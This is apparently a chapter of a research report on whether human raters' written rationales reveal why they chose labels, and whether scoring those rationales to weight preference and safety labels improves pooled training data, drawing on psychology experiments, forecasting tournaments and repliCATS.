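A rationale can be true, relevant and informative but have nothing to do with how the rater chose the label. Rater B might have called the ibuprofen answer harmful because its tone seemed careless, and thought of the kidneys only when asked for a reason. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how often people explain their judgements with reasons they thought of afterwards.

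### Plausible reasons for unexplained choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked to explain a choice, they infer what would plausibly lead a person to make it, much as an onlooker would.

In one study, 52 passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked. In another study, students memorised word pairs and later had to name a detergent. Some pairs, such as "ocean–moon", were meant to prompt a particular answer, in this case Tide. Across eight sets of words, learning the pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students almost never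 cited the word pairs, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

Nisbett and Bellows tested more directly whether people's reports matched the causes of their judgements. Participants read a job application and judged the applicant in four ways. The experimenters varied five details, including the applicant's looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. By comparing groups, they could measure how much each detail affected the judgements. Participants then estimated those effects, as did other people who had never seen the application.

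| Judgement | Participants' estimates and true effects | Participants' and onlookers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy for clients | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

Participants knew what had affected their judgements of intelligence, but the onlookers guessed just as accurately (.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same common beliefs about what makes someone seem intelligent, and that those beliefs happened to be right.

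The evidence for the other judgements is weaker than it looks. Each correlation is based on only five details, so participants could have had considerable insight even where the correlation was near zero. The estimates are also group averages, which can't show whether individuals knew their own unusual reasons. A later reanalysis of the experiment criticised its statistics and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own reasoning.

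Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report the causes of their judgements accurately when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and especially when they have learned explicit rules, as university admissions officers have. A rater applying a written safety policy should therefore be able to say which rule decided the label. The same rater probably couldn't say whether the label was affected by which answer appeared first, or by how bad the previous item was. A developer would learn more about these effects by changing the order of answers and items and comparing the labels than by searching the rationales.

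### Defending the rejected answer

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when an individual gives reasons that could not be the real ones. They asked 120 people to choose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

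People noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once, and at most 26% when every kind of detection is counted, including suspicions they mentioned only afterwards. Some people who missed a swap praised features that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, so they were apparently reporting something real. Independent raters who didn't know which choices had been swapped found the reasons for swapped and genuine choices equally detailed, emotional and confident.

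Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with preference labels. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of the choices, the page where they wrote their reasons showed the rejected answer as their choice. They raised no explicit objection to 91% of the 200 swaps. One rater had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The rater was then shown the other answer and praised its "specific and accurate information", although it wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet.

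The 91% figure probably overstates how many people were fooled. Language models coded the responses and counted a swap as detected only if the rater said this was not the answer they had selected. Complaints about the answer's quality didn't count. Raters couldn't see the two answers side by side at that point. During the task or afterwards, 40% of them showed some awareness of the swaps. The 91% also isn't an error rate for labels, since nobody swaps the answers in ordinary labelling.

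Raters could quickly write a reason for an answer they had just rejected, and Wu found that these reasons were similar to genuine ones in length and writing time. Someone scoring the reasons would have little chance of telling from the text alone that a stated reason wasn't the real one.

### Reasons before or after the label

Writing the rationale first can change a rater's label. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of trained experts. Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about an unrelated decision. The ratings of students who wrote about the jams correlated at .11 with the experts' ratings, compared with .55 for the others (discussed in Ben Newell and David Shanks, *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, The MIT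 Press Reader). In a second study, with 243 students, analysing reasons also moved choices of college courses away from expert opinion.

The usual explanation is that people give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is. A rater who has to explain a preference between two poems might likewise focus on the rhyme scheme. But agreement with experts is a questionable way to measure the accuracy of tastes, since a student who likes a jam the experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that a change of attitude doesn't by itself show harm, and that the new attitude might be better informed.

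Newell and Shanks also point out that most of the students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have been relying on blurred memories. In an early version, students who gave reasons straight after each jam agreed better with the experts, but only five students did this.

The effect also depends on the task. In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that people who thought about their reasons beforehand made worse judgements on an intuitive task and better ones on an analytic task. This fits the crowd studies in which asking for evidence improved labels, because those workers were applying a definition to a text. Writing reasons first therefore seems more promising for checking a drug dose than for judging whether a joke is funny.

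Once a label is final, writing reasons for it can't change it, but expecting to write them might. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) tested this in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. People learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as leg length. Some had to justify 20 of their 250 practice judgements immediately after making them, without knowing in advance which ones. On new bugs, their typical error was 6.2 points on a 50-point scale, compared with 5.5 for people who never gave reasons. In a second experiment with a simpler rule, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8. The statistical analysis favoured no effect in the first experiment and no benefit in the second.

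Hoffmann and colleagues also graded how much information each person's justifications contained. The grades correlated only −.03 and −.16 with success in the two experiments. About 50 people justified their judgements in each experiment, so a true correlation of .2 could easily have gone unnoticed. But a correlation of .5, like that between EQM scores and forecasters' accuracy over a season, would probably have shown up.

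None of these experiments changed only the order of reason and judgement, so they can't show which order is better for labels. A developer could test this by randomly assigning raters to write their reasons before or after labelling the same gold questions. The developer should compare both the accuracy of the labels and how well the rationale scores predict it, because one order might give better labels and the other more informative scores. A third group could give a provisional label, write a rationale and then confirm or change the label, which would show how often raters changed their labels after writing and whether the changes improved accuracy.

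### When people can report their reasons

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon published the classic defence of verbal reports in 1980. They argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they work on a problem, or what they still remember just after finishing. Reports are less reliable when people reconstruct forgotten thoughts or infer causes they never noticed. So asking people to think aloud should give better evidence than asking them later why they did something.

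Raters are usually asked for a reason, which invites them to build a case for their label, so their rationales are only partial evidence of how they reached it. A developer who wanted to know how raters reach their labels could instead ask a small group to think aloud as they read the answers. The recordings would be messier than written justifications and probably harder to score.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that many experiments underestimated people's self-knowledge by asking the wrong question or asking it too late. In the stocking experiment, people usually examined the pairs from left to right. If they preferred each new pair whenever it seemed at least as good as the one before, they would end up choosing the rightmost of the identical pairs, and "quality" would be an honest account of their reasoning. Position would matter only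 because it determined the order of comparison.

A rater could do the same with two chatbot answers, sincerely judging their accuracy but choosing the second whenever they seem equally accurate. The stated reason would be honest, but the labels would still favour whichever answer came second.

Newell and Shanks also describe more direct evidence of insight. In a 2006 study by Lagnado and colleagues, people predicted outcomes from several clues and, after each prediction, rated how much they had relied on each clue. Their ratings agreed well with the weights the researchers inferred from the predictions, and giving ratings didn't affect accuracy. In another study, doctors looked at charts of 12 prescribing policies, one of them inferred from their own decisions ten months earlier. They picked the three most like their own, and 48% included the right one, compared with 25% by chance.

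In a less encouraging 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers, the importance they said they gave to different factors correlated at only .34 with the importance inferred from their choices. Newell and Shanks attribute some of this gap to the brokers giving their estimates only once, at the end. According to Dewey's review, *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, they argue in their 2023 book *Open Minded* that much of the evidence for unconscious influences has failed to replicate.

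The more successful studies gave people a list of factors to rate or a set of charts to recognise. Raters facing an empty text box first have to think of what might have influenced them. A developer who wants to know what influences the labels may learn more from a few sliders for accuracy, tone and length than from a written rationale. The developer could then compare the slider ratings with weights inferred from the rater's choices.

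### Faithful and predictive rationales

A rationale is faithful if it reports what actually led the rater to the label. It is predictive if its features help show whether the label is accurate. A rationale can have one of these properties without the other. The rationale "I picked the second answer because it was longer" may be faithful, but it is a sign that the label may be inaccurate. A pharmacist may recognise a dangerous answer at a glance and work out the explanation only afterwards, but the explanation would still be evidence that the pharmacist knows about drugs.

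Weighting labels by their rationales requires only prediction. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Some raters know more or take more care, which makes their labels more accurate.
2. Knowledge and care also affect what raters write, even if they think of their reasons after choosing.
3. Higher-scoring rationales therefore tend to accompany more accurate labels, whether or not they report the real causes.

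The evidence from forecasting supports the conclusion, and nothing in choice blindness contradicts it. People can invent reasons for a particular choice and still reveal how much they know. But the second premise holds only under certain conditions, which adds two further steps:

4. Raters must be able to put their knowledge into words, and those who lack it must be unable or unwilling to write as if they had it.
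5. If a new task or new incentives change either condition, the scores may stop predicting accuracy, even if the labels are as good as before.

A simple model shows how large the loss could be. Suppose knowledge correlates at $a$ with accuracy and at $b$ with rationale scores, and that nothing else connects the two. The correlation between scores and accuracy is then

$$r = a\,b.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both .7, $r$ is .49, about the figure for forecasters over a season. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the higher-scoring of two raters would be the more accurate one 66% of the time. Suppose the raters then move to a task where what they know is hard to put into words, and $b$ falls to .2. Then $r$ falls to .14, and the higher-scoring rater would be the more accurate one only 54% of the time, though both raters are as accurate as before. The developer would notice this drop only by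 testing the scores again on items with known answers.

The EQM formula still worked with different people and questions, but the task was similar, and the forecasters had no reason to tailor their rationales to the formula. Training improved some forecasters' rationales but not their accuracy, so it may have changed their writing more than their judgement.

The problem would remain even if rationales were faithful, because a rater might honestly report a method that works for medical questions and fails for legal ones. But the developer could see which method the rater was using and ask whether it suits the new task. If a rationale is only predictive, the developer can't assume that the label depends on the stated reason. If B's point about the kidneys turned out to be false, B's label might still be right for a reason B never wrote down.

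## Whether ranking people by their reasons improves the pooled answer

Developers usually pool several raters' labels, which already cancels many individual mistakes. Weighting raters by their reasons helps only if it corrects more pooled labels than it spoils, and that is harder than finding the better of two raters. A score for reasons can therefore correlate with raters' accuracy without improving the pooled labels.

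### One good rater among five

Suppose five raters label an answer safe or harmful. One of them is right 80% of the time, the other four are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right 75.2% of the time.

If the developer knows these accuracies, the log-odds formula used earlier for gold questions, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, gives the best rater a weight of 1.39 and each of the others 0.41. The best rater can now outvote any three of the others but not all four. The pooled label is right if the best rater is right and at least one other agrees, or if the best rater is wrong and all four others are right:

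$$0.8\,(1-0.4^4) + 0.2\times 0.6^4 = 0.805.$$

That is 5.3 percentage points better than the majority vote, though hardly better than copying the best rater's labels. If the developer picks the wrong person and gives the large weight to one of the 60% raters, the result is

$$0.6\,(1-0.2\times 0.4^3) + 0.4\times 0.8\times 0.6^3 = 0.661,$$

a loss of 9.0 points. The possible loss is larger than the possible gain, so the developer has to pick the right person about 63% of the time just to break even.

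Rationale scores might not identify the best rater often enough to help. Average EQM scores identify the better of two forecasters about 67% of the time. If they distinguished the best of five raters from each of the others equally well, that rater would get the highest score only about 37% of the time, because they have to outscore four people at once. The pooled label would then be right 71.5% of the time, so the developer would do better to ignore the scores. Even past accuracy, which identifies the better of two forecasters 75% of the time, would identify the best of five only 48% of the time. These figures are rough, and a score might distinguish an 80% rater from a 60% rater more easily than it distinguishes a typical pair.

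### Why smaller weights are safer

The log-odds formula assumes that the developer knows how accurate each rater is. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the chosen rater is the best one. The chosen rater's expected accuracy is then 70%, and the others' is 62.5%. The formula then gives the chosen rater 1.7 times the weight of each of the others, compared with 3.4 times when the developer is certain. In a vote among five people, giving one person less than double the weight of each of the others always produces the same result as a majority vote.

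Weights have a more gradual effect if the developer keeps the dissenting labels, as the weighted training loss does. The table shows the expected Brier score (lower is better) for the same five raters when the pooled label gives each side a probability equal to its share of the total weight.

| Weight of the chosen rater (others have 1) | Chosen rater is the best | Chosen rater is one of the others | Share of correct choices needed to break even |
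|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.174 | 0.174 | – |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.186 | 37% |
| 3.4 | 0.146 | 0.206 | 53% |

Doubling the weight gains about 0.02 if the developer chose correctly and loses about 0.01 if not. Raising it further, to 3.4, gains only another 0.01 or loses another 0.02. On average, a developer who is right half the time would therefore gain from doubling the weight but lose from raising it from 2 to 3.4.

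### Counting reasons in the repliCATS project

In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) proposed what they believed was the first formal method for turning written reasons into weights. They tested it with data from repliCATS, a project in which people predict whether published findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the study.

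In 2019, 25 participants, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, assessed the same 25 findings from the social and behavioural sciences. For each one, they estimated the chance that a repeat study would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Other teams had already repeated the studies, so the answers were known. Participants first wrote their estimates and reasons privately, then discussed them in groups of five and gave a final private estimate.

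Analysts coded the written answers for standard reasons, such as the size of the sample, the size of the effect and the reputation of the journal or author. The simpler method weights each estimate by the number of different reasons its author gave. A second version gives less credit for reasons that the same person uses all the time. Wilkinson, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *aggreCAT*, a software package for combining expert judgements, give the formula as

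$$w_{ic} = \sum_r x_{icr}\,(1-f_{ir}),$$

where $x_{icr}$ is 1 if person $i$ gave reason $r$ for claim $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $f_{ir}$ is the share of that person's claims for which they gave it. Someone who mentions sample size on 20 of the 25 claims and effect size on 5 gets 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 for a claim on which they mention both. The simple count would give them 2.

People who gave more reasons were more accurate on average. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern for these participants. Yet both reason-weighted pools had poor Brier scores compared with the other methods Hanea and colleagues tried, 21 in all, and mediocre results on the other measures. Every method's Brier score was between 0.11 and 0.15, and Hanea and colleagues don't treat any of the differences as significant. The test gives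 no support for weighting by reasons, but it is too small to show that it does harm.

Hanea and colleagues suggest that the setting may be to blame, because participants could argue face to face, and they doubt that participants recorded all their reasons on the platform. The response rates fit this explanation. On the main question, participants wrote something 84% of the time before the discussion and less often afterwards. Wintle and colleagues give the later rate as 60%, but their count, 325 out of 625, is 52%. The median response was 22 words. Someone who made a strong case aloud but typed very little would have received a small weight.

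The weights could have disappointed even with complete records. Uneven weights make a pool behave like a smaller one. If people's errors are independent and equally large, the effective number of people is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If five people give four reasons for their answer to a claim, ten give two, five give one and five give none, weighting them by number of reasons makes the 25 people count as about 16. Those who give more reasons have to be noticeably more accurate to make up for that loss. The correlation was also measured between people, while the weights changed from claim to claim, and a careful participant might list extra reasons on a claim because it was hard to judge. Counting reasons also treats them all as equally informative, but Wintle and colleagues found that the more accurate participants mentioned some of them, such as effect size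 and reputation, more often.

The most successful method overall gave everyone equal weight and pushed the average away from 50%, turning an average of 60% into about 77%, for example. Hanea and colleagues chose how far to push it using the same outcomes they later used to score the method, which gave the method an advantage. They also warn that it would perform badly if the average were often on the wrong side of 50%.

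People's reasons seem to have been more useful in discussion than as a basis for weights. After participants saw and discussed each other's estimates and reasons, their individual Brier scores improved by 0.03 on average, with 254 estimates getting better and 121 getting worse. This favours showing raters each other's rationales before they give a final label, as in the crowdsourcing experiments on argument.

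### Later repliCATS results

Predictions were much less accurate in a later repliCATS study than in the 2019 test, where the average estimate was on the correct side of 50% for 84% of claims. The later study, *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, reports 29 new replications. Experienced participants classified 61% of these claims correctly, and beginners 69%. A weighting rule, or an adjustment that moves estimates away from 50%, could therefore suit the 2019 claims but fail on newer or more uncertain research.

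The project has also collected data for a much larger test. *repliCATS-SCORE* covers predictions on 4,000 claims, with participants' written reasoning and pooled estimates from 38 methods. The predictions were part of SCORE, a programme on the credibility of research. The Center for Open Science announced the programme's results in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). One of the resulting papers, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), reports attempts to replicate 274 claims, of which 151 replicated successfully. Using the claims that have both predictions and replication results, researchers could compare reason-weighted and equal-weighted pools on far more than 25 outcomes.

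### Thirty forecasts cut to twenty or ten

Karvetski and colleagues ran a larger pooling test in 2026 with data from the 2011–2015 forecasting tournament. For each question that received at least thirty forecasts within two weeks of opening, they took the first thirty. They ranked these forecasts by one indicator at a time, kept the top twenty or the top ten, and compared the Brier score of the smaller pool with that of all thirty. They ran the comparison with both the mean and the median forecast.

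The clearest gains came from ranking people rather than individual forecasts. Keeping only the forecasters with the best past accuracy or the highest average EQM scores improved the pooled forecast. Keeping only the forecasts with the highest individual EQM scores did little, especially for the median, even though those scores were the best single predictor of a forecast's accuracy.

Karvetski and colleagues explain that single EQM scores mainly identify poor forecasts, whose influence the median already limits. Suppose nine people give a 10% chance and one gives 90%. The mean is 18% and the median is 10%. Removing the outlier lowers the mean to 10% and leaves the median at 10%. In the tournament, the median of all thirty was generally more accurate than the mean, so any selection rule had less room to improve it.

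The gains from ranking people by their reasons are probably somewhat overstated. Each forecaster's EQM score was an average over the whole season, so it included rationales written after the forecasts in the pool, which a developer wouldn't have when pooling labels. The formula for this test also used the number of questions a person had answered as a predictor, along with the reasoning patterns. More active forecasters tended to be more accurate, so some of the benefit may have come from choosing active people. Pools also generally became more accurate when Karvetski and colleagues left out people with little or no recent activity, which a developer can do without scoring any rationales.

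Six indicators, two cut-offs and two ways of averaging make 24 comparisons, and about one of them would pass the usual significance test by chance. The consistent advantage of ranking people is therefore more convincing than any single comparison. The comparisons covered only keeping or dropping people, so they don't show how a pool would perform if everyone stayed in with different weights.

### A network that reads the justifications

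Kotamraju and Blanco trained a neural network to combine the forecasts on a question into a single yes or no for each day the question was open, without scoring or ranking the forecasters. Their data came from Good Judgment Open and included 441 questions and 96,664 forecasts with written justifications. A language model converted each justification into numbers, and a second network processed the forecasts in sequence, with no information about who had made them.

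They tested the network with only the forecasts submitted that day (daily forecasts) and with each person's latest forecast from the previous ten days (active forecasts). The table shows the percentage of days on which each method gave the right answer. The weighted vote adds up the probabilities people gave to yes and to no, and picks the larger total.

| Forecasts and method | Whole life of the question | First quarter | Last quarter |
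|---|---|---|---|
| Daily: weighted vote | 73.79 | 67.79 | 83.61 |
| Daily: network, probabilities only | 77.96 | 77.62 | 78.61 |
| Daily: network, probabilities and justifications | 80.23 | 77.87 | 84.67 |
| Active: weighted vote | 77.97 | 72.04 | 88.22 |
| Active: network, probabilities only | 78.81 | 77.31 | 81.11 |
| Active: network, probabilities and justifications | 80.84 | 77.86 | 86.17 |

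With daily forecasts, the justifications raised accuracy from 77.96% to 80.23%. Kotamraju and Blanco conclude that justifications help except in the last quarter of the time a question is open. With active forecasts, a simple weighted vote beat the network in that quarter, 88.22% to 86.17%. Kotamraju and Blanco attribute this to the crowd getting wiser as evidence comes in.

The justifications helped most in the last quarter, when they added 6 percentage points to the network's accuracy with daily forecasts and 5 with active ones, compared with less than 1 point in the first quarter. The network combined late forecasts poorly, and the justifications only partly compensated for this. They may have helped more in the last quarter because justifications written near the deadline often contain news, such as a report that a vote has already taken place. If so, the network was using facts from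 the text rather than the quality of the reasoning.

The network seemed to help most on hard questions. In the quarter of questions that simple votes got wrong most often, the weighted vote was right on 29% of days, while a version of the network that also took the question as input was right on 64%. On the other three quarters, the network was 5 to 9 points worse. Much of this pattern comes from how Kotamraju and Blanco defined difficulty, since even random guessing would beat voting on questions selected because voting gets them wrong.

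The test set had only 88 questions, so an improvement of 2.3 points equals getting about two more questions right on every day they were open. The significance test counted each day of a question separately, even though its right answer stayed the same, so the test probably overstated the evidence.

### Dropping the worst or weighting everyone

A weak score is often more useful for removing bad labels than for promoting good ones. Suppose three of five raters are right 70% of the time and the other two guess. A majority vote is right 72.1% of the time. Dropping both guessers raises this to 78.4%, a gain of 6.3 points, while dropping one guesser and one good rater by mistake lowers it to 70.0%, a loss of 2.1 points. That is a better trade-off than trying to find the best rater in the earlier example, although dropping two good raters would lower accuracy much further, to 60.0%.

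In a vote, cutting both raters' weights to 0.4 has the same effect as setting them to zero, because two full votes beat one full vote plus 0.8. The choice between 0.4 and zero matters more in a weighted training loss, where a label with a weight of 0.4 still affects the model.

Dropping labels makes most sense when the developer has only a score for each label, since such scores mainly pick out the worst. The pool should be large enough to spare a few labels, and the gain will be greater if the developer takes a mean or trains on every label than if they take a median or a majority vote. Even then, the tournament result suggests the gain may be small. Karvetski and colleagues removed at least a third of the forecasts, so the effect of removing only the worst two or three out of thirty is unknown.

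Weighting everyone makes more sense when the developer has an average score for each rater based on many rationales, because forecasters' accuracy kept rising across the whole range of average scores. The weights should start close to equal and move apart only as gold questions confirm that the higher-scoring raters are more accurate. The developer should also compare the weighted labels with equally weighted ones on gold questions not used to set the weights, because the repliCATS result shows that a good correlation between scores and accuracy doesn't guarantee a better pooled answer.

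Many preference datasets have only three to five labels per item, so dropping a weak rater's label may not make the pooled answer more accurate. If two raters are each right 70% of the time and a third guesses, a majority vote is right 70% of the time, and dropping the guesser and settling ties at random gives the same accuracy. Replacing the guesser with another 70% rater raises it to 78.4%. For small pools, a low rationale score is therefore more useful as a reason to pay for another label than as a weight.

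## Whether findings from forecasting carry over to preference and safety labels

Low rationale scores are useful for cutting weights or requesting extra labels only if they are associated with inaccurate labels. The best evidence that they are comes from people predicting political and economic events. Karvetski and colleagues call it an open question whether their EQMs would work outside forecasting.

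### Outcomes, probabilities and pay

Most preference and safety labels can't be checked against an outcome the way forecasts eventually can. A developer would have to fit the EQM formula on the labels that someone can check, such as comparisons in which one answer contains a coding error, and hope that it also works on the rest.

Luck limits how well any score can predict the accuracy of a single forecast, but whether a program runs is already a fact when the rater judges it. For labels on such questions, the correlation between a good rationale score and the accuracy of a single label might therefore be higher than the .19 found for single forecasts.

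Another difference is that forecasters give probabilities, while raters usually choose between two options. Suppose that, across a set of questions, the more likely outcome happens 70% of the time. A forecaster who gives it 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and one who gives it 90% has a worse score of 0.25. If they only had to pick an outcome, both would make the same choices and be right 70% of the time. *Extreme Confidence*, the strongest negative sign for single forecasts, might therefore be of little use for judging which of two labels is right. It would matter more on a graded scale like NVIDIA's, where raters call an answer slightly better, better or much better and so can overstate the difference.

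In the 2011–2015 tournament, forecasters chose which questions to answer and whether to write a rationale. Those who wrote at least ten usable rationales in a season were 0.13 standard deviations more accurate than the average forecaster, so choosing to write was a mild sign of skill, one that disappears when every rater has to write. Choosing one's own questions seems less important. In the 2025 experiment, the scores still predicted accuracy even though people wrote an average of 19.7 rationales out of a maximum of 20, so hardly anyone could have been picking favourite topics.

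Pay could matter more. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a study of reward models, paid annotators $0.05 per item for an expected 20 seconds of work, or $9 an hour. At the same pay per item, raters who spent another 40 seconds writing each reason would earn $3 an hour. A careful rater might then write very little, and a scorer would mistake the effect of the pay for poor judgement. Paying raters by the hour avoids this problem.

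Unlike forecasters, raters also write mostly for someone who checks whether they followed the instructions, rather than for teammates who might argue back.

### Which reasoning patterns have a counterpart

A developer could adapt some of the sixty EQMs to labelling by changing a few words, but others depend on features that labelling doesn't have. The counterparts in the table are untested suggestions.

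| EQM pattern | In a forecast | In a label |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and Rationale Align | The text supports the probability | The text supports the label |
| Simplification Bias | One factor decides a complex question | One feature, such as length, decides between two long answers |
| Confirmation Bias | The forecaster cites evidence for one outcome only | The rater lists one answer's faults without checking the other for them |
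| Fact Based | The forecaster gives specific facts | The rater identifies the error instead of just calling the answer inaccurate |
| Resolution Criteria Deep Dive | The forecaster studies the rules for settling the question | The rater applies the labelling guidelines |
| Statistical Reasoning, Inside View | The forecaster uses or ignores past cases | None for most items |
| Timing | The forecaster considers the deadline | None |
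| Adjusting Up, Adjusting Down | The forecaster moves from a starting probability | None for a simple choice |
| Teaming Agree | The forecaster agrees with a teammate | None for raters who work alone |

The missing patterns matter most for rater-level weights. In the formula for forecasters over a season, the three largest positive and three largest negative coefficients include those for three of the missing patterns, *Timing*, *Teaming Agree* and *Inside View*, which account for 43% of the six coefficients' combined size. In the formula for single forecasts, the two largest coefficients in each direction belong to patterns that a developer could adapt at least loosely. The forecaster formula was much more accurate than the single-forecast formula, so the more useful formula would lose more when applied to preference and safety labels.

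Labelling instructions can also remove patterns that a scorer looks for. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA told raters to begin each justification with a set phrase stating which response was better and by how much, so a scorer that checks whether text and label agree would find at least some agreement in every justification. The instructions also banned first-person statements, so raters could hardly write "I feel", one of the phrases that count as *Gut Based* reasoning. A developer would need to delete the set phrase before scoring and fit new coefficients, because the old ones came from people who wrote as they liked.

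### Whether a short explanation contains enough to score

The justifications in *HelpSteer3-Preference* average 215 characters, or roughly 35 words, the same as the median tournament rationale. But the set phrase takes up nearly 50 of those characters. In the multilingual part of the dataset, the justifications average only 144 characters, which leaves fewer than 100 for the reason itself.

Wang and colleagues counted how many justifications contained words related to particular qualities. About 49% used a word related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", rising to 62% for science and mathematics. About 31% used one related to length or detail. The word list was short, so these figures are probably too low. But "Response 2 is inaccurate" would count as mentioning correctness even though it doesn't identify any error.

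Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, examined how much crowd workers' explanations add to an answer. They compared two datasets, CoS-E and ECQA, that explain the right answers to the same multiple-choice questions about everyday life. ECQA's workers were asked for more detailed explanations, including why each of the other options was wrong.

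| Test by crowd workers | CoS-E | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation adds background knowledge | 30.0% | 85.8% |
| The explanation gives away the answer | 43.3% | 83.3% |
| Workers can pick the right answer from the explanation alone | 43% | 78% |
| Workers prefer the explanation to a restatement of the question and answer | 3% | 73% |

One of the researchers also read 1,221 CoS-E explanations and judged that 88% added no background knowledge. For a question about where to find a cheap book, the explanation was "discount shop retail shop". Another explanation was "This word is most relevant". In the paper's abstract, the share of informative explanations is 88% for ECQA and 7% for CoS-E, but in the introduction it is 93% and 12%. Both pairs of figures show the same large gap.

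Both datasets used the same questions, so the gap must come from how the creators collected the explanations. If a developer accepts any text as a reason, most reasons may be as uninformative as those in CoS-E. An uninformative reason can help identify a careless rater when most other raters write something useful, but it helps little when nearly nine in ten reasons are uninformative. The study can't show whether people who write informative explanations also judge better, because the writers were explaining answers already known to be right.

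Raters can write more if a developer asks them to. NVIDIA's guidelines also required 50 to 250 words on how helpful each response was, separately from the short justification of the preference. Those longer explanations would give a scorer more text to assess, though they explain the rating of one response rather than the choice between two.

### Datasets with written reasons

Several public datasets pair human labels with human reasons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) contains 497,043 safety labels on conversations about dangerous, rude or unethical behaviour. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) covers whether AI systems reveal sensitive information.

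| Dataset | What raters wrote | Raters per item | Main use of the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | One or two sentences, 10 to 50 words | 3 to 5 | Testing and training reward models |
| Community Alignment | A free explanation for 44% of comparisons | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Quality checks, and release for other researchers |
| ProsocialDialog | One sentence per safety label | 3 | Explaining the labels |
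| PrivacyAlign | What the answer leaked or left out, and a rationale | 2 to 6 | Guiding or training a reward model |

Researchers who have trained on raters' reasons have used the content of those reasons. *PrivacyAlign*, for example, gives one reward model the raters' comments on two earlier answers when it scores a new answer to the same prompt. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the reasons to the training loss. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba came closest to filtering by reasons. They kept only test examples with three to seven points, because too many or too few often meant poor feedback. They don't report testing whether the labels they dropped were less accurate.

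None of these datasets is ideal for testing weights. NVIDIA filtered for agreement, which removed many of the outlying labels that weights would affect most. Its raters also had to skip requests for medical advice, so they would not have judged the ibuprofen answer.

Community Alignment gave raters better conditions for writing explanations. It paid them $28 to $90 an hour and had people check what they wrote. But it deliberately offered answers that reflect different values. One rater preferred an answer because it recognised that each child develops at their own pace, and nobody could mark that choice right or wrong. Giving more eloquent raters extra weight would defeat the dataset's purpose.

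*ProsocialDialog* is closer to what a safety team needs, and Kim and colleagues published every rater's label. A typical reason, at 12 words, is "Speaker doesn't have a good reason for borrowing the car and disappearing". Researchers could test whether raters with higher-scoring reasons agree more often with the other two people who labelled the same text. That would be a quick first check, but all three could make the same mistake, and Kim and colleagues warn that the crowd's view isn't the same as moral correctness.

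### When the grader has its own answer

A developer would probably use a language model to score the reasons. If the model's input also includes the label, it may give higher scores to reasons that support the label it would have chosen. The weights would then shift the human feedback toward the model's own labels.

Language models are known to make this kind of mistake with logic. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews experiments in which models tended to accept an argument as valid when its conclusion was plausible, even if the conclusion didn't follow from the premises. Asking for step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably help. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models often wrote logical-looking steps that ended in the same error. A model that considers the ibuprofen answer harmful might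 similarly find B's reasons stronger than A's.

Such a score could look very good in a test. Suppose a rater is right on 70% of items and the model on 80%, with independent errors and two possible labels. The "rationale score" is simply 1 if the model agrees with the rater and 0 if it doesn't. When they agree, the rater is right 90% of the time:

$$\frac{0.7\times0.8}{0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2}=0.90.$$

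When they disagree, the rater is right only 37% of the time. The score contains no information about anyone's reasoning, yet its correlation with accuracy is .57, three times the EQM score's .19 for single forecasts. It is realistic to assume that models can be more accurate than raters, since language models agreed with experts much more than crowd workers did on the data examined in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024).

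Weighting by agreement would suppress the labels the developer can learn most from, the ones where the rater is right and the model is wrong. In this example, they make up 14% of items. The weighting could also affect a large share of the data. When Driss and colleagues had a language model relabel their training set, its choices matched the human ones only 68% of the time.

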